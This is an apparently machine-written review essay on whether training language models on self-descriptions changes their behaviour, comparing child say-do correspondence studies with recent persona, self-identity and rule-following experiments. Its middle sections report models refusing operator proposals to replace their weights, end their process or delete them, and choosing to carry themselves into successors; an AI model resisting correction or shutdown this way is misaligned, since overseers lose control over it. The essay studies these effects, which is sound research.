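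If a child who says they will play with the blocks gets a reward only after playing with them, the reward alone may explain the playing, and the statement may have no effect. A 1987 experiment tested this with 12 adults with intellectual disabilities. Six stated what they would do and earned rewards for doing it. The other six stated nothing, but earned rewards for the same act and heard an explanation of why they had or hadn't received one. Four people in each group improved substantially.

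*Further Refinements and Applications of Say-Do Correspondence Training* (Henninger-McMahon, 2021) describes a follow-up with preschoolers that added a third condition. Children played with the chosen toy about equally often whether they had said they would or an adult had told them to. Rewards for playing with it were less effective when no one had said anything beforehand. Saying something first seemed to help, whether the child or an adult said it.

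A 1990 experiment by Ward and Stare is the closest human parallel to comparing a model's own statements with instructions. Six children earned a reward for playing with a toy after saying they would, and six others earned one for playing with it after an adult told them to. Both methods worked about equally well on that toy, with all six children in the first group and five in the second playing with it more. But five children in the first group also did what they said with an untrained toy, compared with two in the second. When the experimenters went back to rewarding statements alone, five children in the first group still played with the trained toy more than they originally had, at least for a while, compared with one in the second.

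These numbers are tiny. A Fisher exact test counts the possible ways of dividing the successes between the groups. By this test, if the methods were equally good, there would be about a 24% chance of a gap at least as large as five against two, and about an 8% chance of one at least as large as five against one. The second comparison was also biased, because the children who followed instructions had never had a reward that depended on keeping their word. The result justifies little more than running the comparison on models with far more data.

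The evidence for correspondence training is weaker than its long list of successes suggests. Lloyd (2002), in *A review of correspondence training*, notes that the training did not always carry over to new pairs of words and acts, and that researchers nearly abandoned the subject after 1992. In one study, preschoolers kept their word about untrained behavior at school but not at home. In another, with 31 children, adding correspondence training to the usual lessons on resisting abduction did not improve results. Henninger-McMahon counted 220 evaluations in 49 reports and rated only 20% of them high quality. Only six of the reports recorded whether the experimenters had followed their procedure.

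Changing what children say is sometimes enough to change what they do. In *Nonverbal behavior correlated with the shaped verbal behavior of children*, children under six pressed on windows to light lamps and win a present. Between rounds, a Garfield puppet used social approval to steer them toward saying "press a lot without stopping" or "press and wait". Their pressing sometimes changed to match what they said. These statements were easy-to-follow rules for a game the children were already playing. Saying "I played with the blocks" gave a child no such guidance, and acting on it meant giving up a favorite toy.

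### Two ways for words and conduct to agree

Fine-tuning a model on "I always admit when I am unsure" is most like the condition in which children got a snack just for what they said. The children's results suggest that the model will learn to make the claim but may not change its conduct, especially when acting on the claim has a downside. Developers could instead train the model's claims and conduct to match by asking it how it handles uncertainty, giving it questions with known answers, and basing the reward on both its claim and its answers.

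How they define the reward matters a great deal. Suppose a model claims to be candid with probability p and is actually candid with probability q, and that the two are independent at first. A reward of 1 for the claim alone averages p, so a change in q makes no difference to it. A reward of 1 for any match also pays a model that admits to guessing and then guesses. It averages

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

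This average changes at a rate of 2p − 1 as q increases and at a rate of 2q − 1 as p increases. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the rates are 0.8 and −0.6, so training would push the model toward candid answers but also toward dropping the claim. If p fell below one half while q was still low, the push toward candor would reverse, and the model could end up guessing and admitting it. This resembles Risley and Hart's second group, although those children got no snack for a truthful denial. The reversal would also explain why the claims have to stay frequent for conduct to improve.

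If developers reward the model only when it both claims candor and shows it, the average reward is pq, which rises with either p or q. But once the model nearly always makes the claim, this is close to an ordinary reward for candid answers, and an improvement would not show that the claim contributed anything. Repeating the last condition in Risley and Hart's first group would give better evidence. After match training on several traits, developers would train the model only on what it says about a new trait. If its conduct on that trait then changed, and the conduct of a model without the earlier match training did not, the match training would have tied the model's words to its conduct.

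## The view that self-descriptions change conduct

Two studies from October 2026 give the best reasons to expect that training a model on self-descriptions will change how it acts, as well as how it describes itself. Hao and Ho trained models only on statements about what they are, and the models then made different choices in situations that the statements didn't cover. Wu and colleagues trained models on brief first-person reactions to everyday events, which affected how readily the models chose "I don't know" on factual questions. Without these results, we might expect a model to learn to repeat its self-descriptions and otherwise act as before, much as children who earned a snack just for saying they had played with blocks mostly went on ignoring the blocks.

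### Five answers to what "I" means

It is not obvious what a language model's "I" refers to. A person has one body, but a model is a file of weights that can run on many machines at once, in separate conversations, until its developer replaces it with a newer version. Hao and Ho wrote five definitions of the model's self:

- **Weights:** The model is one exact set of parameters. Any copy of them is the same self, and the self ends when no copy exists.
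- **Instance:** The model is one running process and its current context. Even an exact replay is a different individual.
- **Family:** The model is the whole line of past and future versions.
- **Goal:** The model is the outcome it is working toward.
- **Preferences:** The model is its set of stable dispositions.

They trained each of five open models separately on each definition, which gave 25 trained versions. The dialogues covered what the model is, what else counts as the same model, which changes it would survive and when it would end. Because of the filtering, the weights version learned that deleting every copy would be its end, but nothing in its training text described that end as bad.

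Hao and Ho then told each version that it was deployed to check records and that a proposed change needed its approval. The change would replace its parameters, restart its process, retire its model series, or give it a new objective or new preferences. The old and new arrangements both met the team's requirements, so the model had no practical reason to refuse.

According to Hao and Ho, each version refused to lose the thing it identified with more often than the untrained models did, by 45 points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preferences. Their own results for the individual models do not support this. The untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced 97% of the time, so a rise of 24 points is impossible. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rates are:

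| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Version that identifies with it | Other four versions | Published "change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% | +45 |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% | +52 |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% | +27 |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% | +8 |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% | +24 |

Each published figure is close to the gap between that version and the other four trained versions. Compared with the untrained models, the changes are +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6.

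All five versions of a model had the same amount of training in the same format, so comparing them with one another tests whether the content of the self-description matters. The content had an effect in the expected direction for all five definitions. Comparing the versions with the untrained models tests whether training made a model more protective of something than it was before. Training did so for weights, instance and family, but not for goal or preferences.

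The second comparison is also less reliable, because one of the untrained models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide. It gave a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts, and Hao and Ho left undecided responses out of the rates. Without that model, the changes are +21, +29, +41, +16 and 0. Some large reversals don't show in the averages. Untrained Gemma refused every time to let its process end, but after learning that it *was* that process, it refused only 22% of the time.

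### Why most other refusals fell

Each version was also tested on the loss of four things outside its definition of itself. In 14 of these 20 combinations of version and loss, the trained model refused less often than the untrained models. The family version changed the most, with refusals falling from 53% to 5% for the loss of its parameters and from 97% to 41% for the loss of its preferences. This makes sense if the model applies its definition, because a self that consists of a whole model family survives the loss of one set of weights.

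The falls in refusals help to rule out the simpler explanation that reading hundreds of dialogues about when it would end made a model more resistant to any kind of ending, which should have raised refusals for every proposal. The largest exceptions involved retiring the model series, which the instance and preferences versions both refused about 33 points more often than the untrained models. That proposal would also delete every related model and stop all further development, so a model could object to it for reasons unrelated to its own identity.

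In another test, the model had to choose and rank what to carry over to a second deployment. The weights version put its exact parameter values first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained models. That rise is larger than the 74 points Hao and Ho published, so the mistaken baseline does not always exaggerate the effect. The instance version put its accumulated context first 57% of the time, up from 22%, and the goal version put its objectives first 77% of the time, up from 59%. The preferences version hardly changed.

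### When an identical copy survives

The test with an identical copy makes it much harder to argue that the model made these choices because of familiar words, favoring whichever option mentioned parameters after training on 1,200 dialogues about them.

Hao and Ho told the model that another deployment had the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. They also proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work either to this copy or to an unrelated model. The average results were:

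| What "I" refers to | Says the copy is itself | Approves handover to the copy | Approves handover to an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The answers about whether the copy is "me" are self-reports that add little to the training text, which had already taught the weights version that the same parameters are the same self wherever they run. The handover decisions are more informative. The weights version usually refused to have its parameters deleted when no copy would remain, and usually agreed when one would. Both proposals mention deleting parameters, so that mention alone can't explain the difference. The instance version refused both handovers, as its definition implies, because its process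 would end either way.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve an extra copy of themselves that would serve no purpose. Untrained models approved 15% of the time, and the four versions with a self that can exist in several places approved 42% to 53% of the time. Gemma accounted for almost all of the 15%, but its approval rate fell from 69% before training to at most 12% afterward. Approval among the other four models therefore rose more than the averages suggest.

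When the model had to configure its own successor, the family, goal and preferences versions chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained models. The training changed how the models said they would use their discretion. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, which is too strong because the scenario leaves the decision to the model and doesn't specify which configuration the operator wants.

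All of these decisions are forced choices, the second of the four levels of measurement. The study's most serious limit is that Hao and Ho did not test whether a version that approves of extra copies would try to make one if it had access to its own weights.

They also trained each version only once, with a single random seed (the starting number that fixes the random parts of training), so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Testing five models partly makes up for this. Refusals rose in four of the five for weights, instance and family, but in only two for goal. Using a language model to read the decisions is a smaller worry, because that model agreed with an author's labels 97% of the time, and "approve" and "decline" are hard to confuse.

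### Training on reactions to a late bus

Wu and colleagues based their prediction on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy. In it, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable," shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice and remember, how they explain events, and how they cope. Wu and colleagues trained models only on the immediate thoughts and checked whether the rest of the pattern appeared.

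The training data began with 173 everyday situations adapted from clinical cases, paired with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote replies reflecting each of six beliefs about oneself, in three opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. This gave 343 replies for each belief (342 for lovable). The situations and questions were the same for every belief. During training, a system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counselor.

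The main test was a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know which belief each reply was meant to express matched 79.5% of the replies correctly, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The analysis used five kinds of question that the training material did not cover: general statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

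Models had six replies to choose from, so before training they chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a gain of 14 to 24 percentage points. The gain appeared in all ten models, from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and for all five kinds of question.

Most of this evidence also comes from forced-choice questions. Some of it is only self-report, because the model describes itself when it answers the questions about general statements. Even on the coping questions, the model chooses a description of what it would do.

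### Could something simpler explain the shift?

Any fine-tuning can change a model's answers. To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations. For every belief and every training run, the model trained on the belief chose it more often than the model trained on neutral replies.

Copying explains little of the shift. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training text, and 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Items shifted more when the intended reply resembled the training text more closely than the other options did. The items where this difference was largest shifted by 39 points, but those where it was smallest still shifted by 15.

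The trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices with the matching tone, which suggests that the models learned more than a gloomy or cheerful tone. If a model trained on "incapable" had learned only the tone, it would have chosen "incapable", "worthless" and "unlovable" equally often, each a third of its negative choices. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair.

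Another check was less favorable. Wu and colleagues measured how much Llama-3.1-8B favored each reply after the bare prompt "Say something." and subtracted that preference. This left a shift of only 6.1 points, and the trained belief's share of the choices with the matching tone fell to 36%, close to the third expected from tone alone. Most of the shift in that model was therefore a tendency to give certain replies in any situation. This weakens the claim that the model works out what the belief implies for each situation, but it doesn't rule out something like a belief, since some people who feel incapable also say so whatever happens.

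### Saying "I don't know" to questions it can answer

The strongest result comes from a task unlike the training conversations. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions were within 2.2 points of each other in accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then looked only at the questions both versions had answered correctly. On these, the incapable version gave "I don't know" an average probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the capable version. The ratio ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 across five sets of trained versions. The models can't have learned this just by copying the phrase, which occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies. It occurred in 5 of the "worthless" replies, yet that belief had a smaller effect.

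This reaches the third level of measurement, an unrelated task with an answer key. But it only compares probabilities, the models generate no text, and even the incapable version would answer most of these questions. Each effect is also a difference between two trained versions, so it may reflect the incapable version becoming more hesitant, the capable version becoming bolder, or both.

The result gives developers who want a model to admit uncertainty as much reason for caution as for encouragement, because the incapable version withheld answers it could give.

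Wu and colleagues predicted in advance which pair of beliefs would have the largest effect on each task. Some of the main results are below, given as the negative belief's result minus the positive belief's, in percentage points. Each range covers the five sets of trained versions.

| Task | Pair expected to matter most | Effect of that pair | Effects of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a need of its own | Worthless, worthy | −6.9 to −15.3 | −0.6 to −7.9 |
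| Answers "I don't know" | Incapable, capable | +6.8 to +15.8 | −0.6 to +7.4 |
| Stops after hearing that its answer is wrong | Incapable, capable | +9.2 to +13.9 | +0.1 to +12.5 |
| Gives up on hard problems | Incapable, capable | +9.4 to +20.9 | −1.6 to +14.4 |
| Expects bad treatment from others | Unlovable, lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 | +8.1 to +12.3 |
| Accepts an unfavorable division | Worthless, worthy | −0.2 to −18.5 | −1.1 to −26.1 |

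Only the first two predictions clearly held in every set. "Incapable" also had the largest effect on stopping after a wrong answer, but the effect of "worthless" was nearly as large in most sets. The two descriptions had about the same effect on giving up on hard problems and on the model's stated confidence. A generally negative tone could explain both of these last results.

The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own. Models with negative beliefs accepted unfair divisions less often, the opposite of what was expected. Models did not consistently change how often they agreed with a user's wrong answer. Every kind of negative belief lowered accuracy on questions about social situations by 4 to 18 points, which looks more like damage to the models' abilities than a trait.

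Despite these failures, Wu and colleagues did predict the effect on "I don't know" and found it in three different models. But a theory of human beliefs predicted most of the other changes in conduct poorly.

### Do prompts do the same thing?

Wu and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on the belief by putting it in the prompt, as a single sentence or a short description of a person, sometimes with examples. Prompts reproduced the behavioral effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, and both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B. Training changed how often that model answered "I don't know" by 15.8 points, while prompts changed it by at most 2.2.

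The trained models may only have been playing a part that any model can play on request, but if a model follows that part when it answers questions, its conduct has changed. The one-sentence prompt is also closer to a plain self-description than the training replies are, and in Llama-3.1-8B it raised giving up on hard problems by 33.5 points, compared with 13 after training. The prompt results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that training on hundreds of reactions teaches a model something one sentence could not than against the view that self-descriptions change conduct.

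Training does have the advantage that much of its effect lasts when the prompt changes. Wu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with no system prompt and with one that called the model a helpful assistant, and 44% to 88% of the shift remained. That check covered only the questionnaire, and it would be more useful to know whether the reluctance to answer factual questions also carries over to an ordinary assistant.

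Neither study tested whether pure self-descriptions change what a model does beyond hypothetical choices. Hao and Ho used pure self-descriptions but measured only hypothetical choices. Wu and colleagues measured performance on real questions, but their training text hardly ever stated the belief. Extending the "I don't know" result to a sentence like "I always admit when I am unsure" assumes that a model learns much the same thing from stating a trait as from reacting in line with it.

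### The persona selection model

The theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) supports the view that self-descriptions change conduct. It holds that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training narrows these down to one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply, and those traits then affect its replies on other subjects.

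The fuller statement in the forum version of *the persona selection model* describes this as updating a probability distribution over possible characters. In symbols, for a character h, a user's message x and a reply y:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

A character's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training times the likelihood that the character would give the training reply. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to treat the Assistant as timid or as confident, and a timid speaker is three times as likely to blame themselves for missing a bus. Training on one such reply moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of timid. Five replies, if they count as independent evidence, move them to 243 to 1. A timid speaker is also more likely to avoid a quiz question, so the model becomes more likely to say "I don't know" to one without having trained on quizzes.

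The theory gives a similar account of Hao and Ho's results. Human writing has many characters who resist their own end and very few who are indifferent to it. A model that learns what its end would be could therefore infer that it should refuse it, although no training sentence says so. The theory also helps explain why, in Wu and colleagues' study, reactions had a larger effect when presented as the model's own replies than as another person's thoughts.

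The most direct evidence that a description can produce the described behavior comes from an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it actually wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But the statement was in the third person, and answering in German involves no trade-off for a model.

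Evidence also comes from training on demonstrations. Models trained to write insecure code when users had not asked for it have later expressed a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. This fits their explanation, since writing insecure code on request is weak evidence about the writer's character.

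Some evidence also supports the claim that the characters exist before assistant training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that signals of emotion can be read from the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as from versions trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with later training reusing what the model already represents, but it does not show that a self-description would select a particular character.

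### How predictable is the spread?

If training selects a character, a trait learned on one subject should appear on others to a predictable degree. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this with demonstrations of unsafe advice and of flattery. They trained five models on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and on other subjects, such as home repairs. The two rates approximately followed

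Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the repair rate would rise to about 31%.

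Roughly the same line fitted different models and training settings, as one would expect if they all drew on similar characters. When the line was calculated without one model and then used to predict that model's results, it typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice.

One of their results fits the theory less well. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a network, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects than when they trained only the first three, even when the rates of unsafe advice on the trained subject were similar. A model that had inferred a reckless character should also give reckless advice about home repairs, whichever layers were trained. Apparently a model can also learn a behavior that stays closer to the trained subject. Training on self-descriptions might sometimes likewise affect only the model's answers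 about itself.

### What the theory does not promise

The persona selection model is easy to apply after the fact because almost any odd result fits some character. Marks and colleagues, for example, suggest that the writer of insecure code could be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. A stricter test is to predict the character's other habits before checking for them. Wu and colleagues did this for the character they studied, with mixed results.

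Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the theory covers. In one of their examples, the Assistant's preferences seemed to influence text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a water supply. When the model continued the message from the point where the coin landed, it put 88% of the probability on "heads" and 1% on "tails". Across similar tests, the pretrained version gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

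Even if the theory is right, a self-description need not produce the conduct it describes, because its effect depends on what kind of speaker would say it. Marks and colleagues warn that training a model to deny having a system prompt, when it does have one, could make it more willing to lie in general. Similarly, "I always admit when I am unsure" might come from a candid speaker or from one who likes to boast about their virtues.

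The setting would then matter as much as the sentence. A claim of candor is unremarkable as an answer to "How do you handle uncertainty?", but when it accompanies a confident and mistaken date for a treaty, it suggests that the speaker's self-descriptions are unreliable. Training on many such mistaken replies would give the model evidence of a boastful character, and might lead it to invent more dates as well as claim candor more often.

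## The view that self-descriptions mainly change what the model says

Baines and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a shipping charter. When they asked how it would choose a crew, it listed the charter's rules, and it followed those rules 90% of the time when it had to choose. Then they repeated the last stage of training with 2% of the examples changed. The new model recalled the rules about as well and endorsed them about as often, but it followed them only 13% of the time.

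This result is what we would expect if a model learned what to say about itself from one part of its training data and how to act from another. It bears on self-descriptions only indirectly, because the documents in this experiment described AI dispatchers in general and were not first-person statements by the model. Still, it is an unusually clear case of training that changed how a model acted without changing what it said.

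### The dispatch task

The task takes place in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, so the model can't have learned the rules in pretraining. For each voyage, the clerk sees the skills, recent work and prices of several crews, and can choose among them by following the Charter or by maximizing profit.

Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last job, then to the one with more deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lower registry rank. Price doesn't affect this choice, whereas a clerk who maximizes profit hires the cheapest crew.

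Training had three stages. In midtraining, one copy of the model learned from synthetic documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another from documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a third from unrelated text. Next, all three trained on the same general conversations to learn to act as assistants. Finally, they trained on 8,192 examples of the task, each with a one-line reply such as "Assignment: R328=Kest".

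Baines and colleagues set the prices in these examples so that the Charter and the profit motive led to the same crew. The examples therefore taught the models how to do the job without revealing the motive behind the choice. On the test voyages, however, the Charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one.

### What 164 examples changed

GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, chose the Charter's crew on the following share of test voyages:

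| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favor profit | 2% of examples favor the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About clerks who follow the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About clerks who maximize profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the choice of documents made a difference of 85 points. Baines and colleagues then had the clerk choose the cheapest crew instead of the Charter's in 2% of the examples (164), and the difference shrank to 13 points. Using about five times as much midtraining text barely helped, and the model still followed the Charter only 17% of the time. In two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the Charter documents no longer gave a clear advantage over unrelated text.

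The profit documents had a more lasting effect. Baines and colleagues write that 164 examples favoring the Charter also reversed the profit-trained model's preference, but their results table shows that it still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's (46% to 38%).

It may seem surprising that so few examples could outweigh so many documents. But those 164 were the only examples in which the motive made any difference to the answer. Suppose the model chooses by the Charter with probability q and by price otherwise. In an ambiguous example, both methods give the right crew, so q has no effect on the loss. In an example that favors profit, the probability of the right crew is 1 − q. The part of the average loss that depends on q is therefore

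−(164 / 8,192) × ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.9 this is only about 0.046, but it falls as q falls, and none of the other 8,028 examples raises q again. The result shows how little the documents limited the change when every informative example went against them. A real training set would probably contain informative examples on both sides. Baines and colleagues also tested such a mix, with 10% of the examples favoring the Charter and 10% favoring profit, and most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared.

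The model wasn't asked to talk about the Charter in any of the 164 examples. In chat, the two Charter-trained versions remained nearly identical. They did equally well on a quiz about the rules and named about the same number of rules when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to put a rule ahead of profit in everyday dilemmas, such as choosing between a supplier favored by a fairness policy and a cheaper one.

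The question "How would you pick a crew?" closely matches the task of picking one. Vague questions cause many of the gaps between what people say and what they do, but vagueness doesn't explain this gap well. The model may have learned a narrow exception for filling in dispatch forms and otherwise kept its preference for rules. Even so, a developer who tested it only in chat would have found nothing wrong.

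When every example was ambiguous, the model followed the Charter about equally often whatever the extra cost. After the 164 profit examples, the Charter still had some influence, but the model followed it less often as that cost rose. A say-do gap might therefore be hard to find in a test where acting on the stated value costs almost nothing.

### Describing a rule and showing it

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the examples left out. The documents had covered all seven of the Charter's rules. In this experiment, all the examples followed the Charter, but two rules, the limit of three voyages a week and the tie-breaker based on deferrals, never affected the answer.

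On test voyages that depended on the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time after the Charter documents and 19% after unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents changed conduct, but much less than demonstrations did. Even the models without Charter documents were almost perfect on the five rules that the examples showed in use.

Some of the documents' effect also came from demonstrations, because about half of them showed a clerk applying the rules to a case. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B, Baines and colleagues replaced all of these with documents that only described the rules and the clerks' commitment to them. After ambiguous examples, the model followed the Charter 65% of the time with the original documents, 37% with descriptions alone, and 22% with no Charter documents. Description alone produced about a third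 of the gain. A dataset of "I am" statements usually contains no worked cases either, so the 37% figure is the better guide to what such a dataset might achieve.

Removing the worked cases barely changed the model trained on profit documents, which chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time without them and 81% with them. "Hire the cheapest crew" is easy to apply from a description, while the Charter is a procedure with several steps. The descriptions may therefore have failed to teach how to follow the Charter, and not only a preference for following it. If so, a simple trait such as answering briefly should be easier to teach through self-descriptions than a complicated one such as checking facts well.

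In a second experiment, the documents taught eight rules of a fictional programming language called Python 4, and the later examples used only four of them. On problems designed to require the other four, GLM-4.5-Air followed those rules 75% of the time before the examples and 50% after training on 1,024 of them. In Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. Leaving these rules out of the examples was enough to make the models follow them less often, even though the examples did not contradict them. A self-described habit could fade in the same way if later training never gives the model a reason to use it.

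### Rewards in place of examples

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Baines and colleagues used it on the ambiguous voyages, where following the Charter and hiring the cheapest crew both earned the reward. They needed a model that could reason in writing, so they added the weight changes from midtraining to Gemma 4 26B, an assistant Google had already trained.

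When this model answered without reasoning first, the Charter documents raised its rate of following the Charter by only 8 points over a control. With ordinary training on examples, the gain was 20 points according to the paper's results table and 34 according to its main text. When the model reasoned first, the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward.

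The model often mentioned the Charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, its ability to quote the Charter was a poor predictor of which crew it would choose.

### From "AI dispatchers" to "I"

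The documents were about other clerks. A typical one is a post on a professional network in which a fictional auditor explains why an automated clerk may not consider how close a crew is to the quay. A model could learn a lot about such clerks without learning that it is one of them. A first-person statement in the model's own reply avoids that problem, so it might affect conduct more strongly.

Two smaller checks give some reason to doubt this. In the first, Baines and colleagues reminded a Charter-trained Gemma 3 27B that it was an AI dispatcher, or told it by name to follow the Charter. Neither had a significant effect, and only a prompt that spelled out all the rules did. In the second, they added short statements to the model's replies in the training examples. Some stated that an AI dispatch clerk was online, and others that the clerk had made the assignment under the Charter. These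 statements are close to self-descriptions, and they had no strong effect either.

But a stock phrase attached to a form is a weak substitute for hundreds of varied statements about the model's character. Statements of that kind did change what the models chose in Hao and Ho's study. However, no examples in that study favored the opposite choice, and nobody has tested whether the effect would persist if 164 such examples were included.

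The evidence from the dispatch task has other limits. Most of the results come from a single training run, and the models went through a much lighter version of the usual assistant training. Baines and colleagues also used public methods, and they expect that leading AI companies have better ones.

### A personality in the prompt

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for a say-do gap in released models. They gave the models two standard psychological questionnaires. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, or how well people control themselves and pursue goals. They then compared the answers with behavior in tasks adapted from psychology:

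- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** The model pairs words for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and later reviews that confidence. The analysis scores how well its confidence fits its accuracy and how consistent it is.
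- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion and may change its answer.

Across 12 instruction-tuned models, only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with links going in the expected direction 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, although only the last figure was clearly above chance.

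This part of the study probably makes the gap look bigger than it is. For each model, Han and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the default prompt, the amount of randomness in the output, and chance. An instruction-tuned model gives much the same questionnaire answers every time, so its answers vary too little to predict its behavior. A model that described itself as cautious and played cautiously in every run could still show no link between the two.

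Their experiment with personas avoids this problem, because it changed the self-reports greatly. Han and colleagues prompted the models to be agreeable, then used logistic regression to predict from a model's answers whether its prompt had included the persona. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (e^3.95, where 3.95 is the regression coefficient). Each additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. With one of the three styles of persona prompt they tried, the figure for sycophancy reached about 1.4 (e^0.32), so the persona may have had a small effect there. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

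This may not carry over to training, because a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. A trained self-description could have a stronger or weaker effect than a prompted one. Han and colleagues found that six instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than their base versions did. But they ran the behavioral tasks only on tuned models, so we can't tell from their data whether instruction tuning also changed behavior.

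Other prompts have changed behavior. In Wu and colleagues' study, a one-sentence description made some models give up on hard problems more often. In *Lumen-bench*, a few sentences telling the model to evaluate requests carefully and refuse unethical or harmful ones were associated with a drop in harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8%. These prompts were more closely related to the task than "agreeable" is to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma, which may be why they worked better.

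A model's self-reports can change hugely while its behavior barely changes, so a developer who trains a model on self-descriptions can't count a better questionnaire score as evidence of better behavior.

### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced one kind of self-statement to its source by counting phrases in training data. In Dolma, a pretraining dataset, "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the much smaller set of conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion.

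What OLMo 2 said about itself changed during fine-tuning. Šekrst gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability of various next words. The probability of "feelings" was 0.1% after four trillion tokens of pretraining and 25% after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens. The share of continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI rose from 2% to 31%.

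These self-statements behave like a rule for answering certain questions. When asked "Are you conscious?", the finished model answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When asked for one word with no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. Removing the hidden markers that indicate whose turn it is to speak cut the share of continuations with a first-person reference to being an AI from 34% to 5%.

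The most relevant test for conduct didn't ask about consciousness. Šekrst asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, and in 24 of 25 attempts it described a human day, with walks by the river and jogging in the park. The model could write as an AI, since it did so in about half of the entries when asked for a fictional AI's diary. Fine-tuning had taught it to say "as an AI" when answering some questions, but it did not use that description when writing about its own day.

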